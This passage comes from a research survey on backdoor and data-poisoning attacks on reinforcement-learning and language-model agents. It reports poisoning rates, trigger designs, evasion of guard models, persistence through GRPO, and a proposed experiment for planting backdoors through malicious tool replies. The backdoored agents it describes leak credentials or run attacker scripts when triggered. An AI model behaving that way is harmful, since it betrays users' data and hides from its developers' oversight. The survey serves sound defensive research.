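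The highest success rate, 91.3%, came from one of 12 combinations. The others ranged from 31.4% to 86.5%, and the median was about 51%. In every comparison, the success rate was higher for networks with a long memory, which the researchers attribute to the delay between the victim's response and the points it earns. The largest losses required heavy use of the trigger. In Boxing, the attack's best case, the victim's return fell by 84% when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on the trigger, but by only 18% when it spent 10%.

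SCAB isn't always stealthy. In Pong, one victim scored 15.3 against a normal opponent after the attack, compared with 18.9 after clean training. An attacker would also have to distribute the opponent with code that keeps score and switches between policies, which might look suspicious to a buyer expecting an ordinary neural network. But the backdoor was hard to remove. In Surround, a further 128,000 training steps against normal opponents lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

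### Poisoned tools and copied sessions

Developers often start training a language-model agent by having it copy *traces*, the recorded sessions of a larger, stronger "teacher" model working through many tasks. *Malice in Agentland* tests three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent trained this way. The attacker can supply poisoned traces, release a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with a website or tool that the teacher uses.

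In the main experiments, the target action was a tool call that sends the user's private data to the attacker's server. The researchers counted the share of tasks in which the agent made that call. They used the benchmarks τ-bench, where an agent uses tools to serve customers, and WebArena, where it navigates websites.

An attacker who supplied the traces directly needed few of them. On τ-bench, adding 100 poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones (a 2.5% poisoning rate) gave a 97.1% attack success rate for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The success rate was 1% with 80 poisoned traces and zero with 40. On WebArena, where each item was a single observation and the action that followed, 454 poisoned items (a 1% poisoning rate) gave a 99.1% success rate, and about 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

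The backdoored models completed about as many ordinary tasks as clean ones. Larger models were no safer, and with 5% of the τ-bench traces poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and almost 100% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The kind of trigger and target action mattered more. At 5% poisoning on WebArena, a natural-sounding trigger worked 98.2% of the time, while a random string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. When the target action was to visit the attacker's website instead of leaking data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks because the visit took it away from them. An agent that leaked data along the way could still finish its task normally.

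To test backdoored base models, the researchers heavily poisoned a model and then trained it further on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on τ-bench and every time on WebArena. A detector that compares the model's activity with the directions in which training had changed its weights flagged every attack, but also 97% of the harmless τ-bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena ones.

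The tampered environment is the closest of the three to Daze, but it plants the backdoor through supervised training. On τ-bench, the researchers made a tool's reply include instructions to send the customer's details to a remote server. On WebArena, they hid similar instructions in web pages. The teacher sometimes obeyed, and its sessions became training data from which the student learned to copy its actions. Scores only helped decide which sessions to keep, so the student never learned from the consequences of its own actions.

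On τ-bench, the student leaked data in every test after training on 4,000 traces, 200 of them poisoned. On WebArena, it leaked data in 91.7% of tasks after training on about 54,000 items, 1,242 of them poisoned, even though data collection included two rounds of filtering by language models.

The trigger in these tests was the whole injected instruction, so the student might have obeyed it even without poisoned training. Before training, it did so in 17% of τ-bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Training on the poisoned traces raised those rates by about 83 and 51 percentage points. A student trained on clean traces would be a fairer comparison, since learning to use tools might alone make a model more likely to carry out such instructions. The result is best described as a learned weakness to one particular instruction. It doesn't show that a tampered environment can teach a student to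 leak data when it sees a harmless-looking trigger.

### What the screening tools missed

The researchers ran the training data through four existing safety models. The table gives the share of poisoned items each one caught, followed by the share of clean items it wrongly flagged.

| Screening model | Direct, WebArena | Direct, τ-bench | Environment, WebArena | Environment, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
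| Granite Guardian | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% / 0.6% | 4.3% / 6.3% | 69.3% / 0% | 9.7% / 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0% / 0.2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% / 9.3% | 7.8% / 51.8% | 6.6% / 6.0% | 20.8% / 50.3% |

AprielGuard's result on poisoned web pages is the only useful one, but filtering with it would still leave about 380 poisoned items. In the direct attack, 225 poisoned items had some effect and 454 made the backdoor reliable. The researchers didn't retrain a student on the filtered data, so the strength of the remaining backdoor is unknown. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half the clean τ-bench data because customer-service sessions naturally contain addresses and card details.

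Two guardrails that checked the agent while it worked did little better. On τ-bench, the student from the tampered environment still leaked data every time. The researchers argue that these guardrails check inputs and actions in isolation, although whether sending customer data somewhere is legitimate or theft can depend on the session.

The researchers also found that reinforcement learning on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. They gave the τ-bench model trained on 5% poisoned traces three rounds of GRPO on 200 clean tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing the task. Task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents.

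According to *Malice in Agentland*, the backdoor survives because an agent can leak data and still complete the task, so rewarding the outcome doesn't discourage the leak. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The trigger never appeared during GRPO, so the model presumably rarely leaked data, and even a penalty for leaks would rarely have applied.

### Benchmarks that teach insecure habits

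Some coding agents improve by rewriting their own instructions and tools after each round of tests, while the language model's weights stay fixed. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied what happens if an attacker supplies the tests. In the main benchmark, the agent had to write programs that fetch a web page over a secure connection. Every test server had an untrusted security certificate, so a program could pass only by switching off the certificate check. Skipping the check may be reasonable for an internal test server, but on the public internet it lets an attacker impersonate a website.

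Roesner and Kohno then gave the agents ten ordinary web tasks with valid certificates, three times each. The table shows how many of the 30 programs left out the check. The last column shows the result after further rounds on a benchmark that penalised this flaw.

| Agent | Language model | After poisoned benchmark | After clean benchmark | After targeted clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, in both runs | 0 | 8 |
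| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | Not tested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, modified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30, in both runs | 0 | 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30, in both runs | 0 | 0 |

The attack failed on the Darwin Gödel Machine until Roesner and Kohno changed the agent's internal prompt, which an attacker who only supplies tests could not do. The original prompt told the agent to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks. The other two agents had no such instruction, and the attack worked on them without any changes. With Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, the attack failed in one agent and succeeded in the other two, so the agent's design mattered as well as the model.

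SICA includes a committee of language models that reviews each change. In one run, the agent flagged the missing check as bad security practice, but the committee's only feedback was to simplify the wording, and the instruction stayed. Further rounds on a clean benchmark, or on a general security benchmark with a certificate task added, didn't remove the behavior, and only the benchmark that targeted the flaw had much effect.

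This is more a general flaw than a backdoor, because it appears in ordinary web tasks without a secret trigger. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack that does use a trigger. Its poisoned tasks include an instruction to behave a certain way when the trigger is present, and the agent copies that rule into the skills it saves for later. In both studies, the attacker changes the agent's written instructions or tools but not the model's weights.

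Roesner and Kohno's attacker also controls the score, so their attack isn't reward-free as Daze is, but it didn't require a false score. The tests checked whether the program fetched the page, and the servers' certificates made the insecure method the only one that worked. A developer who wrote the same tests but bought the servers from a malicious supplier could get the same result. Reinforcement learning on such servers might also train the habit into the model's weights, though Roesner and Kohno didn't test this.

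### The missing experiment on tool replies

A malicious tool can also do harm without planting a backdoor. *Trust No Tool* (2026) tests agents on tools that behave normally until a call contains a particular combination of details, and then turn harmful. The benchmark involves no training, and the danger ends when the user removes the tool. To plant a backdoor, a tool would have to change the model during training so that the model still took the target action later, when using harmless tools.

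Several studies come close to testing whether a tool or environment can plant a backdoor during reinforcement learning without changes to the reward. Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor while the model learned from its own answers, but they did it through the prompts. *SilentCall* (2026) trains a model to make a hidden tool call and includes an optional round of GRPO, but the attacker writes the reward to favor making the call when the trigger is present. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which an attacker tampers with what the agent reads from its tools, but the aim is defensive, and the model is rewarded for ignoring the malicious instructions and finishing the original task.

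The missing experiment would train a language model on multi-turn tasks, with tests that the attacker can neither see nor change. The attacker would control only the tool replies and what the model's commands do. The model itself would have to make the target tool call at least occasionally, and instructions in the tool reply could cause it to do so. If a model obeyed them 17% of the time, as the untrained student did on τ-bench, about 77% of groups of eight independent attempts would include at least one such call. A model that had learned to ignore instructions from tools would make far fewer of these calls.

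The call would also have to improve the model's chance of passing the tests. Suppose a malicious sandbox in the calendar task returns useless output after the trigger unless the model makes the target call. Two of eight attempts make the call, and one of them passes. The other six all fail. The successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven have −0.38. The two attempts with the call therefore average about +1.13, so training makes the call more likely.

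A simulated customer could provide a gentler incentive, as SCAB's opponent does. It could become more helpful after the target call, and the developer would see no broken tools.

To show that a backdoor had formed, the researchers would have to test the finished model with clean tools and a harmless-looking trigger that contained no instructions. They would also have to compare it with a model trained on clean tools and with one trained with the same trigger but without consequences for ignoring it. They should also record how often triggered tasks fail during training. A developer might investigate if one supplier's tasks failed in an odd pattern, so an attack that worked only by ruining many sessions would be easier to catch than Daze.

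## Which deep reinforcement learning guarantees hold for language models?

Rathbun and colleagues proved that SleeperNets plants a perfect backdoor in any task, provided that training finds an optimal policy. Their proof relies on a false reward that cancels the agent's later rewards. A language model that writes a single answer has no later rewards, so a much simpler false reward should be enough. But developers also penalise language models for moving away from their behaviour at the start of training. The proof does not include this penalty, and the penalty can prevent a language model from learning a backdoor that would be optimal in a game.

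### Two tasks that defeat a fixed reward

When the trigger appears, TrojDRL gives the agent a fixed reward of +c for taking the target action and −c for any other action. Rathbun and colleagues designed two small tasks on which this reward scheme fails.

In the first task, the target action ends the game, while the other action leads to a state that gives a reward of c at every later step. If c = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the target action earns 1 when the trigger appears at the start. The other action earns −1, but the later rewards add 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, for a total of 8, so the agent ignores the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues say this failure occurs when γ > 1/2, but they leave the first later reward undiscounted. Discounting it raises the threshold to γ > 2/3, though the difference hardly matters because developers usually set γ close to 1.

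A larger c would make the attack work if the task's own rewards stayed at 1. But in the proof, the task is chosen after the attacker has chosen c, so the proof shows only that no single c works on every task. An attacker who knows the task may still find a c that works on it.

The second task shows how a fixed reward can damage normal play. A fast route and a slow route lead to a goal worth c, and the slow route has one extra state. The trigger appears with probability p at each state along a route, and when it does, an agent that has learned the backdoor collects c. The extra state adds pc to the expected reward, while arriving one step later reduces the goal's value by (1 − γ)c. If p is greater than 1 − γ, the agent takes the slow route even when it sees no trigger at the start.

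With γ = 0.99, this happens at poisoning rates above 1%, far more than most attacks on games use. But if the attacker's reward is 40 times the value of the goal, the threshold falls to 0.025%. Rathbun and colleagues had to set c to 40 for TrojDRL's weaker version to reach its 57.2% success rate on the highway merge, and the agent then lost about 9% of its normal return.

### A reward that cancels the future

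SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on what comes next. In a triggered state, the agent receives

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × value of the next state.

The agent later collects the value that this formula subtracts, so the two cancel. In the first task, the next state is worth 10, or 9 after discounting. An agent that ignores the trigger gets a false reward of −9 and later earns 9, for a total of 0, compared with 1 for the target action.

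The attacker also changes the reward on the step before the trigger, subtracting the value of the triggered state and adding the value of the same state without the trigger, both again discounted. The agent then gains nothing by meeting the trigger, so it no longer has an incentive to take the slow route in the second task.

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about a task with these rewards:

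- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there.
- A policy is optimal in the other states if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An algorithm that finds an optimal policy must therefore produce a backdoor that is reliable and stealthy. The theorems hold at any poisoning rate above zero, so an attacker can't use them to work out how many items to poison.

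In practice, the attacker doesn't know the true values and estimates them from the recorded episode. SleeperNets has a setting for how much of the later value to cancel in triggered states, and changing it shows how well the theory explains the results. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Task and size of c | Nothing cancelled | Half cancelled | All cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
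| Car racing, c = 5 | 23.2% | 29.1% | 97.1% |
| Car racing, c = 10 | 22.3% | 73.7% | 100% |
| Highway merge, c = 5 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 33.5% |
| Highway merge, c = 10 | 83.5% | 78.0% | 99.3% |

On the car-racing game, the attack worked reliably only with full cancellation, as the theory predicts. On Breakout, every setting gave 100% success. SleeperNets reached 100% success in all six environments, while TrojDRL's weaker version reached 57.2% on the highway merge. These figures come from the best setting for each attack in each environment.

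The theory doesn't predict the result for the highway merge with c = 5, where full cancellation should have been enough. The standard deviation was 57.7 percentage points, which matches one complete success and two complete failures. Two of the three runs apparently never found the optimal policy.

### One answer leaves no future to cancel

The SleeperNets paper doesn't work out the case where an episode is a single answer, but the result follows from its formulas. The episode ends after the answer, so the next state has a value of 0 and the false reward reduces to 1 for the target answer and 0 for any other. Neither counterexample applies in this case. The first needs rewards that arrive after the action. The second needs an agent that can prolong its episode to meet more triggers, and a language model can't choose its next prompt.

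In single-answer training, the supplier of a reward model or checker can therefore, in principle, plant a backdoor using only a fixed reward within the normal range.

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, made the same distinction between one-step and multi-step problems. They studied attackers who use no trigger and want an agent to follow a complete target policy, while every reward stays between 0 and 1. They proved that changing the rewards, which can be enough in one-step problems, can fail with only two steps.

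In their example, the attacker wants the agent to stay in a state that gives a reward of 0.25 per step, for a total of 0.5. The agent could instead move to a second state and take the target action there, which gives a reward of 0.6. The attacker can lower the move's reward to 0, but 0.6 is still more than 0.5.

The example depends on a rule that the attacker may not change the reward for a target action. Rangi and colleagues impose this rule because an agent under their attack takes the target action almost all the time, so changing those rewards would mean tampering throughout training. A backdoor attacker has less reason to accept the rule because the trigger is rare. Without the rule, the attacker could raise the reward for every target action to 1, and staying would yield 2. But a backdoor attacker can still fail if most of the ordinary action's reward comes later, at steps without the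 trigger, as in the example behind Q-Incept.

Rangi and colleagues also proved that an attacker who changes both rewards and actions can always succeed against any near-optimal learning algorithm, even when the changed rewards must stay within the allowed range. This agrees with Q-Incept's results in games.

### Many turns and one final score

When an agent repairs a program over many turns, its actions affect later turns, but it often receives only one reward, a test result between 0 and 1. No published theorem seems to cover backdoors in this case, so the argument below is only a sketch.

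The first counterexample works because small later rewards can add up to much more than any single reward. With one final score, no action can be worth more than 1. A bonus of 1 for the target tool call therefore outweighs any damage the call does to the score, except when the call turns certain success into certain failure, in which case the bonus and the damage are equal. The attacker doesn't need rewards that grow with session length.

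The second counterexample is harder to avoid. Suppose the agent passes the tests in 40% of sessions, or 30% if it makes the target call. The table shows the average return under three ways of rewarding the call.

| What the attacker does to the score | Trigger, call made | Trigger, no call | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 for the call and keeps the test result | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gives 1 for the call and 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
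| Keeps the test result if the agent makes the call and gives 0 otherwise | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

In every row, making the call is the best response to the trigger. But in the first two rows, a session with the trigger has a higher return than one without it, so if the trigger is in a file, the agent gains by opening more files to look for it. Under the first rule, the agent could collect the bonus several times. Without discounting, the threshold p > 1 − γ then becomes p > 0, so any nonzero poisoning rate gives the agent a reason to prolong the session.

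The third rule removes that reason but makes the agent slightly better off avoiding the trigger. It also fails if the call always ruins the task, because the score is then 0 either way. Putting the trigger in the user's request would avoid the problem, since the agent doesn't choose the requests it receives, but a tool supplier can't put it there.

SleeperNets also assumes that the trigger can disappear on the next step. In a language-model session, it usually stays in the context, so every later turn counts as a triggered state. Applied literally, the first theorem would require the target call on every turn until the session ends. An attacker who wants a single call has to define the target over the whole session, and the published theorems don't cover such a target.

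### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Even for a single answer, the theorems leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. The formula is much older than language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it back to statistical physics and control theory. Dividing the probability of the target answer by that of an ordinary answer gives

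final odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β).

Suppose the starting odds of the target answer are one in a million, and it scores 1 while every other answer scores 0. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises the odds to about 0.02, so even after perfect training the model gives the target answer about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million, which raises the odds to about 485, and the model gives the target answer 99.8% of the time. The smaller β is the usual setting reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

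Without the penalty, any reward advantage makes the target answer optimal, however small the advantage is, but its size matters once the penalty is added. If scores must stay between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, training can multiply the target answer's odds by at most 22,000, so an answer whose odds start below one in 22,000 never becomes the more likely one. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the best policy gives some probability to every answer the starting model could produce, so the "always" in SleeperNets' first theorem can't hold exactly.

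The stealth guarantee carries over better to language models. When each episode is one answer, the formula applies separately to each prompt. On a prompt without the trigger, the attack changes neither the reward nor the starting model, so the best policy there is the same as in training without the attack.

An attacker who supplies a reward model can widen the gap unless the developer rescales the scores. A gap of 2 with β = 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 with β = 0.05. The size of the gap may also help explain why Rando and Tramèr needed so much more poison to change the language model than to corrupt the reward model. They found that a higher poisoning rate made the reward model reverse its rankings by wider margins. With β = 0.1, doubling a gap from 0.5 to 1 raises the factor from about 150 to 22,000. A reward model that gets most rankings wrong by small margins can therefore have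 little effect on the language model.

For agents that act over many turns, *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces the immediate reward in the formula with the reward still to come. A tool call that spoils the task then has a smaller or negative gap, and the exponential magnifies the loss.

A strong penalty also holds back the learning developers want, as it did in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, so they can't just raise β until they are safe. Some developers use no penalty, and the training objective that Guo and colleagues give for their attack doesn't include one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the starting model.

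The formula also describes only the policy that perfect training would reach. Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts produced 8,000 answers. A one-in-a-million answer would almost certainly not appear among them, so a training run of that size would not reach the policy that gives that answer 99.8% of the time.

### Triggers that occur naturally

SleeperNets' theorems require a trigger that never occurs in the original task. Such a trigger is easy to create in games. For a simulated car with one vase in its surroundings, Rathbun and colleagues used sensor readings that would indicate four vases as the trigger. In language-model training, a made-up word meets the requirement, but an angry tone or a topic such as AI does not. Rathbun and colleagues expect their attack to still work if the trigger occurs naturally, as long as this is rare enough.

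The odds formula gives a rough estimate of how rare honestly scored prompts with the trigger must be. Suppose honest scoring gives 1 to the ordinary answer and 0 to the target answer, and the attacker reverses these scores. If a share q of the prompts with the trigger have honest scores, and the model can't distinguish them from the poisoned ones, the average gap in the attacker's favour is 1 − 2q. Without a penalty, the attack works as long as q is below one half. With β = 0.05 and starting odds of one in a million for the target answer, the gap has to exceed 0.69 to make that answer more likely than the ordinary one, so q has to be below about 15%.

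Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, tested natural triggers in simple games. In one game, the agent crossed a grid with ten randomly placed lava squares. The trigger was five of these squares forming a plus sign, and the target behaviour was to walk into the lava. The backdoored agents walked into the lava in 93% of triggered episodes and reached their goal in every clean episode. But these figures cover only agents that had scored at least 90% in both kinds of episode, and most agents trained on this task never met the researchers' performance threshold.

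In another game, the trigger was a particular combination of colours on nine wall squares, one of about ten million possibilities. The agents often misfired on similar combinations. Ashcraft and colleagues reduced these misfires by including near misses in half of the clean training environments. The theorems can't predict such misfires because they treat each state separately, whereas a neural network applies what it learns in one state to others that look similar. Ashcraft and colleagues also gave the attacker full control of training and poisoned a fifth of the environments, so we can learn little from their results about what a weaker attacker could do with a natural trigger.

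### What a poisoning rate counts

Since the theorems don't say how much poison an attack needs, the evidence comes from experiments that count different things.

| Attack | Item counted | Poisoned items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL on Atari games | Time step | 20,000 | 0.025% |
| Rathbun and colleagues' SleeperNets on Breakout | Time step | Not fixed in advance | 0.001% |
| Rando and Tramèr | Human comparison | About 2,100 | 5% |
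| Guo and colleagues | Prompt | 200 | 1.5% to 2.4% |
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | Pretraining document | 250 | 0.00016% of tokens |

The 0.001% for SleeperNets is low partly because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the attack success rate was at 100%.

The shares in the table are measured in different units, so they don't show that pretraining is 30,000 times easier to poison than preference training. A time step holds one action and one reward, while a comparison holds two complete answers. Guo and colleagues' attack used 200 prompts with 40 answers each, which can be counted as 200 items or 8,000, although the share is the same either way. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is small only relative to the 260 billion tokens in the whole dataset.

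A more useful question is whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned items or a fixed share of the training data. The best evidence for pretraining comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger came before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

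The spread of poisoned items across training matters as well as their number. In a second set of experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the attack needed more poisoned items when they were packed densely into each batch of training data. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. TrojDRL's attack on Breakout also failed when its poisoned steps were bunched together.

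In Rangi and colleagues' theory, the number of changes their combined attack needs grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. A run 100 times as long needs about ten times as many changes, but they make up only about a tenth as large a share of the run.

Rando and Tramèr, by contrast, found that the proportion of poisoned data mattered more than the number of poisoned examples. Guo and colleagues found that 200 poisoned prompts worked about equally well regardless of the amount of clean data. These findings can both be true because only Rando and Tramèr's clean data rewarded refusals.

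Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments don't settle the matter because of how they built their datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. But their datasets always contained equal numbers of refusal examples and poisoned examples, and the rest of the clean data was harmless instructions. In Rando and Tramèr's data, by contrast, honest comparisons outnumbered poisoned ones by 19 to 1 at the poisoning rate where the attack began to work.

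But honest refusals can't be the whole explanation. In Sanderson and colleagues' supervised training, these refusals outnumbered the poisoned examples by about 49 to 1, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time before PPO. PPO probably makes the difference, because the model has to write harmful answers before the honest prompts train that tendency away. If so, the ratio of poisoned to honest prompts matters as well as the number.

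## Does reinforcement learning remove a backdoor that was planted earlier?

An attacker who plants a backdoor before reinforcement learning begins needs no access to observations, rewards, actions or the environment afterwards, as long as the backdoor survives. Backdoors generally survived in three studies from October and November 2026, where training on ordinary tasks left the attack success rate close to its earlier level. But most of these training runs were short, and clean training has removed a backdoor when the reward discouraged the kind of behaviour the attacker wanted.

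Hubinger and colleagues raised the problem in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They built models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year, then trained them with PPO to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the backdoor stayed active. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version wrote slightly more insecure code after this training. Hubinger and colleagues thought the increase could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

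### Why an honest reward can miss a backdoor

At each step, GRPO changes the weights roughly in proportion to the sum, over all sampled attempts, of

advantage × gradient of log π(attempt | prompt).

If the trigger never appears in a prompt or a tool reply, no term in this sum depends on how the model responds to it. Suppose the agent that repairs the calendar program has a backdoor that makes it send out passwords after it reads a certain comment in a file. If no training task contains the comment, the agent never sends the passwords during training, so no reward reflects that behaviour. Training can still change the agent's response to the trigger, but only as a side effect, because the same weights produce all its behaviour.

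Even if the trigger appears during training, the reward may not penalize the backdoor, because an agent can leak data and still complete its task, as *Malice in Agentland* points out.

A very reliable backdoor would be harder to train away with a penalty for leaking passwords, even for a developer who knew the trigger. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so the penalty cancels out if all eight attempts in a group leak the passwords. This happens in about 92% of groups with the trigger when the backdoor works 99% of the time, but in only 11% when it works 76% of the time.

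### Backdoors from pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through every stage of training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents). They then used clean supervised training to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands, followed by DPO on Anthropic's safety comparisons and GRPO on 200 terminal tasks. The target action was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

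The experiments used two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user might well type in an ordinary request. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the target command, except in the last column, which gives the success rate for a single attempt. All figures are averages over three training runs.

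| Trigger | Model size | After supervised training | After DPO | After GRPO | Single attempt, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| File path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

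DPO changed the success rates by at most about one percentage point. GRPO lowered five of the six rates by 2 to 4 points and slightly raised the other. It did weaken the rare-string backdoors, which were the weakest, removing between a quarter and almost half of their remaining success rate. But the differences between training runs were larger than these changes. For the 4B model with the rare string, the success rate after GRPO ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

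Clean supervised training made the backdoor usable. Before that training, the 4B model with the file-path trigger produced the command for only 30% of prompts, because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

The file path probably looks so much more dangerous than the rare string partly because the two were tested on different requests. Hu and colleagues tested the file path on requests to set up software, where running a downloaded script is a natural step. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and excluded requests to download or install anything. The backdoor itself is real, since models trained without the poison never produced the attacker's command, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger.

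The form of the poison mattered more than any of the later training. The results above come from documents that state the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about computer systems. When the documents contained sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the 4B model's rate after GRPO was 3.2% for the file path and zero for the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training on conversations overwrites a response pattern more easily than a rule the model has learned as fact.

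Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, for the 4B model with the rare string. After GRPO, the command still appeared for 1.4% of prompts, though this figure comes from a single training run. Attack success rose with model size in all the main experiments, and they expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but a 4B model is too small to settle that.

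### Backdoors in someone else's model

Many developers start from a model that another company has trained. For example, the makers of the coding tool Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when the starting model has a backdoor. Their trigger was a comment in a program, and the target action was a command that uploads a file of credentials.

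In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the developer first trained the model on 5,000 clean software-repair sessions, then ran 150 steps of GRPO. The reward was 1 for fixing the fault, partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no patch. They tested the backdoor on 100 unfinished sessions, with the trigger either at a random point or at the earliest possible one. The attacker had trained the "refined" models in the table further, as explained below.

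| Model | Backdoor | Random point, before GRPO | Random point, after GRPO | Earliest point, before GRPO | Earliest point, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |
| 3B | Refined | 21% | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| 7B | Refined | 74% | 76% | 34% | 42% |
| 30B | Refined | 37% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

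Before the developer's training, the ordinary backdoors worked 100% of the time at a random point. Supervised training therefore removed most of their effect, and GRPO left the rest almost unchanged. Zhan and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can amplify a backdoor, citing the rises from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%. They made only one attempt at each of 100 sessions, so differences of that size could easily be chance, and they leave open whether the increases would recur.

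GRPO also did little to improve the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. The 7B model with the ordinary backdoor went from solving 20 of 300 benchmark tasks to 27, the 3B model stayed at 20, and the 30B model fell from 16 to 14. Because the training barely changed what the agents did on ordinary tasks, it is a weak test of whether reinforcement learning can remove a backdoor.

The refinement changes two properties of the supplied model. One is strength, meaning how probable the target action is when the trigger appears. The other is whether ordinary training tends to reinforce the backdoor or erode it. Let G_b be the gradient of the model's loss on the target action, G_c the gradient of its loss on clean tasks and η the learning rate. One small step of clean training then changes the loss on the target action by about

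−η (G_b · G_c).

The backdoor weakens if the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, as Zhan and colleagues found for all three ordinary backdoors. After the refinement, the gradients pointed in slightly similar directions, so a small step would be expected to strengthen the backdoor. The attacker estimated the clean gradient from separate sessions of the same kind and never saw the developer's data.

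In the 7B model, the refinement raised the attack success rate after supervised training from 20% to 74%, without reducing the number of tasks the trained agent solved. But the formula describes only one step of supervised training, and the refined backdoors eventually weakened. Planting the ordinary backdoor in the largest model cut the number of tasks it solved from 101 of 300 to 20, which would give a buyer good reason to choose another model.

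### Repairing a poisoned model

An attacker can use reinforcement learning to repair the damage that planting a backdoor does to a model's abilities before publishing the model. In *Kerkoporta*, the attacker plants the backdoor with supervised training, which makes the model worse at programming, then runs a short phase of GRPO on clean tasks. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks. The target action is a command that makes the user's computer report everything typed into its terminal.

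| Model | Stage | Terminal tasks | Software repair | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B | After planting the backdoor | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B | After 12 steps of GRPO | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B | Clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B | After planting the backdoor | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B | After 22 steps of GRPO | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

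The 4B model recovered most of its lost ability, and its backdoor stayed as reliable as before. The researchers say the same of the 9B model, but its scores hardly moved. The 9B model matches the clean model only if one excludes timed-out attempts, which a user would count as failures.

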